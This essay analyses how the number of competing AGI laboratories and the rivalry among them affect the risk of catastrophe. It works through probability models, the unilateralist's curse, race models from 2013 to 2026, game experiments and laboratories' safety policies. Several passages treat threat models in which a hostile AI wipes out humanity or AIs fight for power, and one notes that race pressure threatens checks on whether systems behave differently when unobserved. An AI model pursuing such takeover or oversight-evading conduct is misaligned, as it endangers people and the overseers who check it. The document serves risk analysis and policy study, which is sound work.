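The 2006 argument was about the first project to cross a threshold, and observers cannot predict which project that will be when leads are short. With several laboratories weeks or months apart, a take-off could begin at any of them, including one that was not leading the month before.

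## How the number of independent projects affects the first success

If a take-off could begin at any of several laboratories, the number of laboratories may affect how it turns out. Adding projects has effects even if they don't react to one another. Yudkowsky compared creating superintelligent AIs to dealing cards, where the ace of clubs is an AI that kills everyone. Some people hoped to build only AIs that never grow beyond a fixed level of ability. Yudkowsky thought this would not help unless those AIs were strong enough to stop the unlimited ones, because other projects would keep creating superintelligent AIs.

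Suppose that *n* projects each build such an AI, and that each AI independently has a probability *p* of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 10%, the chance is 10% with one project, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

The formula holds only if every project gets to launch its AI. Under a first-mover effect, the first AI prevents all later launches, so the risk stays at 10% whether there are ten projects or a hundred. If each safe AI instead has a 50% chance of being able to stop all later ones, ten projects carry a total risk of about 18%, much closer to the risk from one project than to the risk from ten that all launch.

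For anyone who accepts the first-mover effect, then, the number of projects matters mainly because it affects who comes first and how soon.

### Who comes first, and when

Three calculations show how this could work. They are illustrations with invented numbers, and not estimates for real projects.

If every project has a 1% chance of success each year, however long it has been running, then two careful and eight careless projects together succeed at a rate of 10% a year. The first success takes ten years on average, and the chance that it comes from a careless project is 80%. With four careful and sixteen careless projects, the average wait falls to five years, but the chance that a careless project succeeds first is still 80%. Adding projects in the same proportion brings the first success forward without changing that chance. Adding ten careless projects to the original ten, however, would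 raise it to 90%, because the mix would change.

The closest data on the real mix of careful and careless projects come from the 2020 survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues, which found that 18 of 72 projects were working on safety. If the other 54 were all careless and every project were equally likely to come first, a careless project would come first 75% of the time. Neither assumption is safe, because many of the 54 had no known position on safety, and a large laboratory is much more likely to be first than one person's hobby project.

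The second calculation lets careless projects go faster. Suppose that skipping precautions doubles a project's speed, so that each careless project succeeds at 2% a year. With two careful and eight careless projects, the chance that a careless one is first is

(8 × 2) / (8 × 2 + 2 × 1) = 16/18 ≈ 89%

The careful projects' chance of succeeding first has fallen by almost half, from 20% to 11%. The careless projects' increase from 80% to 89% looks modest because they were already likely to succeed first.

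Both results assume that success is equally likely every year, as if the missing idea could come to someone at any time. If AGI instead takes a fairly predictable amount of work, adding projects in the same mix changes the odds. Suppose a careless project needs between 5 and 15 years, with every length equally likely, and a careful one between 10 and 20. With one of each, the careful project finishes first one time in eight. With ten of each, a careful project can finish first only if all ten careless ones take more than ten years, which has a chance of less than one in a thousand. Adding projects tends to shorten the time the fastest one takes, and the fastest is more likely to be careless.

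The third calculation concerns safety research that any project could use. Suppose that this research succeeds at a rate of 5% a year and each AGI project at 1% a year. The chance that the safety research is ready first is

5 / (5 + *n*)

The chance that safety research is ready before the first project succeeds is 83% with one project, 50% with five and 33% with ten. To keep it at 83% with ten projects, safety research would have to go ten times as fast. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the first project to succeed will use the safety research if it is ready.

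A commenter on Yudkowsky's September 2008 blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, apparently the AGI builder Shane Legg, predicted that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. Anyone who waited for the solution was therefore unlikely to be first. Another reader replied that there was no point in finishing sooner without knowing that the plan would lead to a good outcome.

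The same commenter also thought that people who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. If so, each new project helps safety research as well as competing with it. But if each of nine additional projects raised the rate of safety research by half a percentage point, safety would be ready first 49% of the time, compared with 33% if they added nothing and 83% with a single project. To keep the chance at 83%, each additional project would have to add five percentage points, as much as the entire initial rate of safety research.

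### What the builders of 2008 understood

Yudkowsky had met many of the projects' leaders, and his descriptions of them in *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008) give some indication of how careful the projects were. At one of the first AGI conferences, he had lunch with a man who ran a funded AGI project at a major corporation. The man had a lot of computing power, better academic credentials than Yudkowsky and many more years of experience, but he was also a creationist. Yudkowsky did not see how someone who was wrong about where human intelligence came from could know enough to build it. He concluded that there was "no test you needed to pass" before starting an AGI project.

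He described nearly everyone in the field as rushing to write code, without waiting for a theory precise enough to keep a self-improving system stable. He thought they were cleverer than the average AI researcher but well below the best. In his view, the most capable people knew how hard AGI was and made their careers in narrow AI, which left the field to those who did not see the difficulty. In his other post, he wrote that he had "sort-of-succeeded" in convincing one builder to take Friendly AI into account. The builders could easily imagine someone else beating them to AGI, but he doubted that killing everyone by mistake felt as real to them.

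This comes from one man, who led a rival institute and thought most of his competitors were not good enough. He did not do a count, and he admitted that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking. But a 2008 review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* also said that few people trying to create an AI seemed to understand the possibilities Yudkowsky described.

His chapter in that book, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), extends the complaint to AI research as a whole. He wrote that the field in 2007 had no idea that anything was missing, rather than having rejected Friendly AI. His footnotes give two partial exceptions. A widely used textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and called for more research, and a journal had just published a special issue on machine ethics, mostly about narrow systems.

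Yudkowsky also warned against assuming that later builders would be like those of 2008. A breakthrough might attract much more capable people, and nobody could predict how well they would understand safety by looking at the existing builders. Such people arrived with deep learning, and several of them gave safety as a reason for founding their laboratories. His account is therefore useful evidence about the small projects of his time but weak evidence about the large developers of 2026.

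### The most optimistic group decides

A project that understands the danger and wants the best for everyone can still make a terrible decision. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how this becomes more likely as the number of groups grows. In one of its examples, twenty nations could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everybody.

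In this model, an action has a true value, positive or negative, which nobody knows. Each group estimates that value and acts if its estimate is above zero. The errors average out at zero, so no group is biased towards acting. But the action happens if even one group takes it, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of several unbiased estimates tends to be too high. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the object's value.

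Suppose that going ahead is truly worth −1 and that each estimate has a standard error of 1. A single group goes ahead only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.841⁵ ≈ 58%

The same formula gives the other values in this table.

| True value of going ahead | One group | Five groups | Twenty groups |
|---|---|---|---|
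| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The effect is greatest when an action is bad, but not by much compared with the size of people's errors in judging it. In 2006, people's estimates of what a first AGI would do ranged from curing ageing to causing human extinction, so the errors were large.

One possible historical case is that of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak. They are surer that Thomas Austin made a mistake when he imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia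 in 1859, expecting them to do little harm.

Yudkowsky described his younger self as this kind of optimist. Until late 2002 he had careful arguments for accepting the risk and continuing as fast as possible. He later believed that his early designs, if they had worked at all, would have been fatal.

### Can the groups correct for this?

Groups that know about the curse can allow for it. A group's decision matters only if no other group would go ahead, so each group should estimate the action's value on the assumption that all the others have decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious this should make each group if true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Two groups should act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1. With four groups and a true value of −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that someone goes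 ahead from about 50% to about 9%. If the action were good, with a true value of +1, at least one of the four would still act 94% of the time.

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, showed that the best rules for identical groups are also stable, meaning that no group could do better by departing from them alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a blog article, adds that the curse applies only to groups that follow their own impressions naively. In its example, fifteen people each decide whether to write a paper that might be harmful, and their impressions are right 75% of the time. If they all naively act on their impressions, a harmful paper gets written 99% of the time. Rational people would write only about 15% of the time when the paper looked good to them, and by the article's formulas a harmful paper would get written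 about 43% of the time.

This is a large improvement, but 43% is still a bad result. A majority vote among the fifteen would approve a harmful paper less than 2% of the time. With five groups and a true value of −1, requiring three of them to agree reduces the chance of going ahead from 58% to 3%.

AGI projects would find it hard to make the correction without talking to one another. Each would need to know roughly how many others could go ahead, and the 2006 lists missed small companies and all of deep learning. They would also have to trust their competitors' judgement about as much as their own. Yudkowsky thought most other builders did not understand the problem, so he would hardly have taken their willingness or reluctance to go ahead as evidence.

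Another objection is that people who ignored the majority have done a lot of good. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably would not have. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset too much respect for authority. History is also a poor guide to this particular risk because people could recover from nearly all the mistakes it records, and no historian could record an experiment that killed everyone.

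The model fits AGI imperfectly in two other ways. It assumes that the action has the same value whoever takes it, but a careful project's AGI might be much safer than a careless one's. It also counts only groups able to act. In 2006 no group could build AGI, and even with 72 projects in 2020, only a few might become able to at about the same time.

### Mistakes that everyone makes

All these calculations treat the projects as independent, but real projects read the same papers, hire from the same universities and use the same methods, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. In the curse model, the number of groups matters less when they share errors. If half the variance in the five groups' estimates comes from an error they all share, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 58% to about 41%. If they share the whole error, the chance is 16%, the same as for one group.

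When every project shares an error, neither a vote nor a search for the safest design can correct it. In his published chapter, Yudkowsky feared that the field would accumulate powerful, public techniques that could be combined into an unFriendly AI but were useless for building a Friendly one. He gave neural networks as an example, because their users can't see how they reach decisions. If he was right, a dozen projects using neural networks would all take the same risk. The most capable systems of 2026 are all neural networks.

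Sharing also makes projects faster. Yudkowsky feared the "mob" of builders rather than the individuals he met, and did not panic when another of them promised AGI within five years. The mob could learn from its members' partial successes and collect tricks that worked. If the tricks spread, the waiting times in the first calculation are too long, and ten projects together may reach AGI more than ten times as fast as one.

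### The case for several projects

More projects could also produce better ideas about safety. If each independently has a 10% chance of finding a safe design, ten projects have a 65% chance of finding at least one. But this helps only if the first project to succeed uses a safe design. In a soft take-off, that project might have years to adopt one found elsewhere, but in a hard take-off, a safe design at a slower laboratory would be of no use.

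The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend plurality on the assumption that several AIs survive and share power. Suppose that each new AGI has a 10% chance of having goals aligned with humanity's. If one AGI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people might survive as the weaker partners in a coalition, as small states do. They tentatively prefer having many AGIs, although they acknowledge that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs.

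Whether having more independent projects improves the odds depends on how many aligned AGIs people would need as allies. Suppose there are ten AGIs, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned. If one aligned AGI can protect everyone, the chance of having at least one is 65%, compared with 10% for a lone AGI. If at least three are needed, the chance falls to 7%, which is worse than with a lone AGI. If any one hostile AGI can wipe out humanity, as the first-mover argument assumes, all ten must be aligned, and the chance is practically zero. The case for multiple projects is much stronger if each AGI is more likely to be aligned. At 50% each, the chance that at least three of the ten are aligned is 95%.

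In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, several AIs can share power only if the second arrives and prepares a defence before the first is ready to attack. If an attack takes six days to prepare and a defence three, the second AI must arrive less than three days after the first. They expect this gap to be shorter when there are more projects. They also argue that an AI with many possible rivals is less likely to attack, since it would have to defeat all of them and might not be sure that it was first.

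Adding more independent projects would, by itself, shorten the time between the first and second success very slowly. If ten independent projects each have a 1% chance of success per year, the second success comes on average 11 years after the first. Reducing that average to three days would take about 12,000 projects. Leads between real laboratories are short because the laboratories copy one another and buy the same chips, which would be true with three laboratories as well as thirty.

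A single project would avoid the unilateralist's curse and leave more time for safety research, but the outcome would depend on its judgement alone. Bostrom and colleagues discuss an odd rule with the same weakness, under which only the tallest person able to act may decide. The rule removes the bias towards acting but does not correct the tallest person's mistakes. With a true value of −1, that person goes ahead 16% of the time, compared with 3% for a majority of five. The majority does better because it combines five independent judgements into one binding decision, which several projects with no agreement among them could not do. A lone project would also hold whatever power a successful AGI gave it, with no competitor able to object.

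## How rivalry changes the care each project takes

The calculations so far gave each project a fixed level of care, regardless of its rivals. But a team that is afraid of losing may take fewer precautions than it would alone. This was already part of the worry in 2006. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the worry into a small mathematical model.

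### The race model of 2013

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

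The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, this makes up for only a small difference in capability. If µ is 0.5, the least capable team can beat a fully careful team of any capability by taking no precautions.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's safe success would be. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

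Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought AI research was close to this situation, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, there are two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *se* and the gain is ε*se*/µ.
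- If it wins, its AI is more dangerous by ε. Since it wins with probability 1/*n*, the cost is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *se*/µ = 1/*n*, and therefore

*s* = µ/(*en*)

If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, every team takes full precautions and the race causes no disasters. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). Adding teams makes each one less careful because it is less likely to win and face the risk it adds, while skipping precautions still raises its chance of winning by the same amount.

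With *e* = 1 and µ = 4, two teams take full precautions, but five teams each choose *s* = 0.8, which gives a 20% chance of disaster.

### What the teams know about one another

In the second version, each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals'. A capable team will probably win anyway, so it can afford more precautions. In equilibrium it chooses *s* = *x*/*T*, up to a maximum of 1, where *T* = *en* − *e* + 1. The most capable team always wins. Averaged over the possible winners, the probability of disaster is

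*T*^*n* / ((*n* + 1)µ^*n*) if µ is at least *T*, and

1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*T*) if µ is smaller.

In the third version, everyone's capability is public, and what matters is the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That would also be its expected payoff, whereas staying second is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses this level of safety, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. For µ of at least *e*, the average risk is

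1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)^(*n*+1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*)

and for smaller µ the last term drops out. Adding teams raises this risk because the average gap between the top two is µ/(*n* + 1). At µ = 4 it falls from 1.33 with two teams to 0.67 with five.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster at µ = 4:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
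|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 8% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 12% | 27% |

With five teams, halving the enmity reduces the risk about as much as removing three teams. Knowledge raises the risk in every column, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors enough that they called it a curse. Teams are always safest when they know nothing, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 42% if capabilities are public and 56% if they are private.

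### When more teams make the race safer

In the table, adding teams lowers the risk in only one case. With private knowledge and *e* = 0.5, five teams are slightly safer than two. The difference is clearer at other values of µ, but its direction varies. At µ = 1 the risk is 72% with five teams and 56% with two, while at µ = 6 it is 0.5% with five and 2.1% with two.

When capabilities are private, a team skimps on safety only if its capability is below *T*, and it then wins only if every other team is even less capable. At µ = 6 with two teams, *T* is 1.5, a quarter of the range, so the chance that both teams fall below it is 1/16. With five teams, *T* rises to 3, half the range, but the chance that all five fall below it is only 1/32. The best of five weak teams also tends to be closer to *T* than the better of two, so it takes more care. But at µ = 1, every team is below *T*, so adding teams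 only makes each of them take less care.

This exception offers little reassurance about a dangerous race. At *e* = 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when µ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5%. At *e* = 1, µ must be above about 7.3, where the risk is 2.5%. The exception also depends on the teams knowing nothing about one another. As Armstrong and his co-authors pointed out, anyone who split a project for this advantage would have to stop the new teams from remembering each other's capabilities.

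### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe if it accepts the delay, but in 2006 nobody knew how to make a self-improving AI safe, however slowly they worked. Suppose that even the best precautions work only 70% of the time, so that a team with safety *s* succeeds with probability 0.7*s*. All the payoffs shrink in the same proportion, so the teams make the same choices, but the five teams that caused a 20% risk now cause a risk of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. A zero in the table therefore means only that the race adds no danger.

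In the model, safety work also does nothing except slow a team down. In practice, some of it improves the product, since customers want a system that follows instructions and doesn't embarrass them. A company will do that work without any agreement with its rivals. The race threatens precautions that customers don't notice, such as checking whether a system behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being watched.

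Enmity is the same for everyone in the model, but it varied widely in practice. OpenAI's founders were far more afraid of Google than of a university group. Governments can have even stronger fears. Lawfare quotes the American vice president, JD Vance, as warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese influence, which is close to an enmity of 1. It also quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as telling his department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". These statements do not show that any laboratory took fewer precautions as a result.

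The model also fixes the number of teams, but distrust of existing developers helped to create OpenAI and xAI. If distrust creates new teams, *e* and *n* rise together. Going from two teams with *e* = 0.5 to five with *e* = 1 raises the risk in the public case from 12% to 45%, much more than either change would alone.

### Luck, and the projects that come second

The 2013 model has no luck in it, because the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed this. They modelled two states whose scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, and gave the first state a chance of winning equal to

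1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time when *m* = 1 and more than 99% of the time when *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the result becomes the same as in the 2013 model.

Decisive races, in which luck matters less, are usually more dangerous because cutting corners raises the chance of winning more. Luck also weakens the case for keeping capabilities secret. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only when the decisiveness *m* was above about 6, where a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. Public knowledge was safer in races with more luck, because a state that knows it is far ahead or far behind has less reason to cut corners.

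Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated this with the American missile programme. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Ignorance probably sped up the start of the programme. But the American total had passed 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after the United States had discovered its mistake and must have had another cause.

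They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a losing project may run dangerous tests before the race ends. When both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 1, and neither state knows its own capability, each may take as little as half the precautions it would take if only the winner's counted. Each benefits from the other's care without sacrificing anything for it, and bears only part of the risk from its own carelessness. The original assumption is more reasonable for a hard take-off, since there may be no second AI. In a slower take-off, every project that comes close to AGI can do damage.

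A state that is behind might also use a dangerous technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that a moderately hostile laggard would hold back unless it caught up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of that paper, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a wide gap is always safer, because a team that cannot win has no other way to use its AI.

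### When firms can watch each other and slow down

In the 2013 model, each team chooses how careful to be only once, so it cannot respond when it sees a rival being careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily in the background. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end all their profits.

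Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing at full speed increases both firms' profits by 20% a year and that keeping pace with safety research increases them by 10%. Both firms do better by pacing if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above about 10% a year. At low risk only racing is stable, and at high risk only pacing is. In between, both are stable, and two firms with identical interests might race or pace depending on what each expects of the other.

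A second two-player model, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), gives a similar result with simpler arithmetic. A player who races accepts a safety level of 0.85 and is more likely to win. If the players are equally capable and luck matters fairly little (an uncertainty parameter of 0.1), a player who races alone wins 82% of the time. Let *W* be how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely, which is the same as enmity. If only the winner's safety matters, a player gains by racing against one who has stopped when *W* is above about 0.39. If the other player is already racing, the threshold for joining in falls to about 0.10. Between these values, each player is best off doing what the other does.

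If this is roughly right, the danger depends heavily on what firms can see of each other. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing was harder to sustain when a firm could hide its newest systems until release, because it could build a large lead before its rival noticed. The 2013 model implies the opposite, because each team makes a single secret choice and can use knowledge of its rivals only to judge how many corners it has to cut. When firms can respond to each other, a careful firm can also use that knowledge to check that its rival is being careful.

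But high risk doesn't always make firms stop. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises. In some of the modelled races, firms keep going even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

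The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation, which is that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that success is worth 5 to the winner, that a disaster costs every firm 10, and that any winner has a 40% chance of causing one. The winner can expect

0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1

A firm that stands aside while another wins has an expected payoff of −4. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome worth 0, but if someone is going to build it, each firm would rather do so itself. A firm's leaders might therefore sincerely call the technology dangerous and still hurry to build it.

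*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that no disaster is bad enough to deter competitors who regard coming second as infinitely bad. The premise nearly guarantees this conclusion, since such competitors would accept any finite risk to avoid losing. It would be more useful to estimate how much competitors actually fear losing.

### How strong would the pressure have to be?

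Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the effect of rivalry. In this model, three laboratories go from an AI that automates the programming of machine learning to one that surpasses the best human experts in everything. If they race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule made all three go at the speed best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%.

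At racing speed, one more month of delay would raise the chance of survival from 25% to about 27%. A laboratory gives up this benefit partly because it prefers earlier profits and partly because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. But Gan calculated that these two reasons together supplied less than a tenth of the incentive needed to make a laboratory race so fast, and that the rest had to come from the contest to be first.

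The calculation assumes how fast the laboratories race. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at that speed. The result shows how strongly laboratories would have to care about being first if they behaved like this, but it isn't evidence that they do behave this way. With a lower risk of 25% at full speed, the contest's share of the difference between racing and the common rule falls from 65% to 44%, by Gan's preferred average.

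In Gan's model, adding laboratories also makes each one move faster, as long as the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same. If each additional laboratory adds its own danger, the laboratories may each slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Unlike the 2013 model, this model also distinguishes openness about capabilities from openness about discoveries. Rivals who learn how capable a system is may decide they need to hurry. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Real laboratories publish late and keep some work private, so they get only part of this benefit.

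### What people do when they play the race

All these models predict what calculating players would do. To see what people do, researchers have turned the race into a game with repeated rounds, based on models such as the one in *To regulate or not* (2019). In each round, a player chooses between safe development and faster, unsafe development. A setback affects only the player who developed unsafely.

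In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game online in pairs. In each round, a safe move advanced a player by 1 step, while an unsafe move advanced them by 1.5 steps and earned more. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and players did not know when it would end. The player further ahead at the end won a prize of 100. A winner who had made only unsafe moves had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. This chance was proportionally lower for winners who made fewer unsafe moves, and players who finished behind did not face this risk.

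For a player who makes the same move in all nine rounds, playing unsafe is better in the 10% version whatever the rival does. In the 90% version, the better move depends on the rival. Two safe players earn 59 each on average, while a player who plays unsafe against a safe rival earns only about 12. Against an unsafe rival, playing safe earns 5.4 and playing unsafe earns 6.8.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people who disliked risk would play more safely. Neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns and found that people responded to their opponents. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would make an unsafe move in the next round.

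The effect of falling behind, which is in the paper's title, is less certain. In the fullest analysis, players who had been safe were more likely to turn unsafe if they were behind, but the result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. For players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was the reverse. The researchers found these patterns by searching after their first predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

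The experiment couldn't measure how much competition itself reduced safety, because everyone in it had one rival and the same prize to win. To measure that, some people would have to play alone or against more rivals. Setbacks in the experiment also affected only the player who had them, while the disaster people feared in 2006 would have hit everyone.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) did vary the number of players, from two to five, but the players were language models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but still lost track of the score, so their moves are poor evidence of what a company's managers would do.

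### What laboratories have done

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public safety rules, is the clearest case of a laboratory tying its precautions to its rivals. The company had promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, but it dropped this promise in version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

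This resembles the public version of the 2013 model, in which the leader's safety is Δ/*e* and falls as its lead shrinks. One defense of Anthropic's change is that a lone pause achieves little. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule for all of them. But if every laboratory adopted Anthropic's condition, none would pause while they were close together, which is when, according to the models, the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

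The same company had made a similar decision earlier. Anthropic (2023) wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. A release at that point would have pushed the field forward, so the company waited to offer Claude to customers until the best public systems had narrowed the gap.

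In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set conditions for doing so, including that it would announce any such change publicly.

There are also reports of hurried testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. The model launched one day before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had been given six months. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o, and said in 2025 that automated tests had made its work more efficient. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites the 2024 resignations of several safety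 researchers, including members of an OpenAI team, who worried that release dates were taking priority over safety.

It is harder to show that competition caused any of this. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no close rival, and reportedly spent days testing later models when it had several, as the 2013 model would predict. But by then it had also gained investors who wanted revenue, begun releasing models more often, and built better testing tools. Organisations without a rival also ignore warnings to meet a schedule. NASA wasn't racing anyone in January 1986, when it launched the space shuttle Challenger after engineers had warned that the cold might damage its seals.

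The available cases are also a biased sample. Outsiders learn of rushed tests mainly when employees complain, while companies tend to announce the delays that make them look responsible. A company that wants to drop an expensive precaution has a reason to blame its rivals even if they had little influence on the decision. The written policies are better evidence because they commit a company in advance to treating its rivals' behaviour as a reason to change its own, but they don't show how much less careful the company will be.

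A more convincing test would compare many releases by the same laboratory. If the laboratory tested similar models for less time when a rival was about to launch, competition would be a likely cause. Outsiders would need internal dates to make this comparison, including those of releases that the laboratory postponed or cancelled.

The simplest version of the 2013 model also predicts too little caution. When capabilities are public and the top two teams are almost level, it predicts that the leader will take almost no precautions. In 2026 the leading laboratories were close together, yet they still tested their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after safety incidents. Luck, enmity well below 1, or the fear of losing customers could each explain this care.

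## Proposals for coordinating or limiting the projects

If competition makes projects less careful, slowing them all down or having fewer of them would help. In 2006 nobody had the authority to do either, so proposals differed mainly in whose cooperation they needed. Yudkowsky (2006) sorted them on this basis. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent, determination and money. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large body, such as a country's voters or the world's governments, to act the same way. A unanimous strategy needs everybody, because a single defector can ruin it.

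Universal compliance with a rule can be much less likely than majority compliance. Suppose that each of ten projects independently has a 95% chance of keeping to a rule. More than half will almost certainly keep to it, but the chance that all ten will is only 60%. For the 72 projects in the 2020 survey, the chance that all would keep to it is 2.5%.

A single group can usually speed up a useful technology, but slowing down a dangerous one requires the cooperation of a majority. Stopping one altogether tends to require everyone's cooperation, and Yudkowsky thought plans that depended on this were hopeless.

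### Why Yudkowsky wanted to build the first Friendly AI

Yudkowsky argued that which kind of strategy would work depended on how much damage one hostile AI could do and on what Friendly AIs could do about it, so people could not simply choose the kind they liked best.

| Can one hostile AI cause a catastrophe alone? | What can Friendly AIs do? | What could work |
|---|---|---|
| No | One of them, with help from human institutions, can hold off any number of hostile ones | An easy local strategy |
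| No | A majority of them can protect people from a few hostile ones | A majoritarian strategy |
| Yes | The first can stop all later hostile ones | A very difficult local strategy |
| Yes | None can stop people from building one AI after another | Only a unanimous strategy |

In the majoritarian case, most researchers would not want to build a hostile AI, and they would copy any safe method that worked. A law could make them publish their safety plans, or punish those whose AIs did damage. Some people would break the law, but most AIs would be Friendly and would limit the harm.

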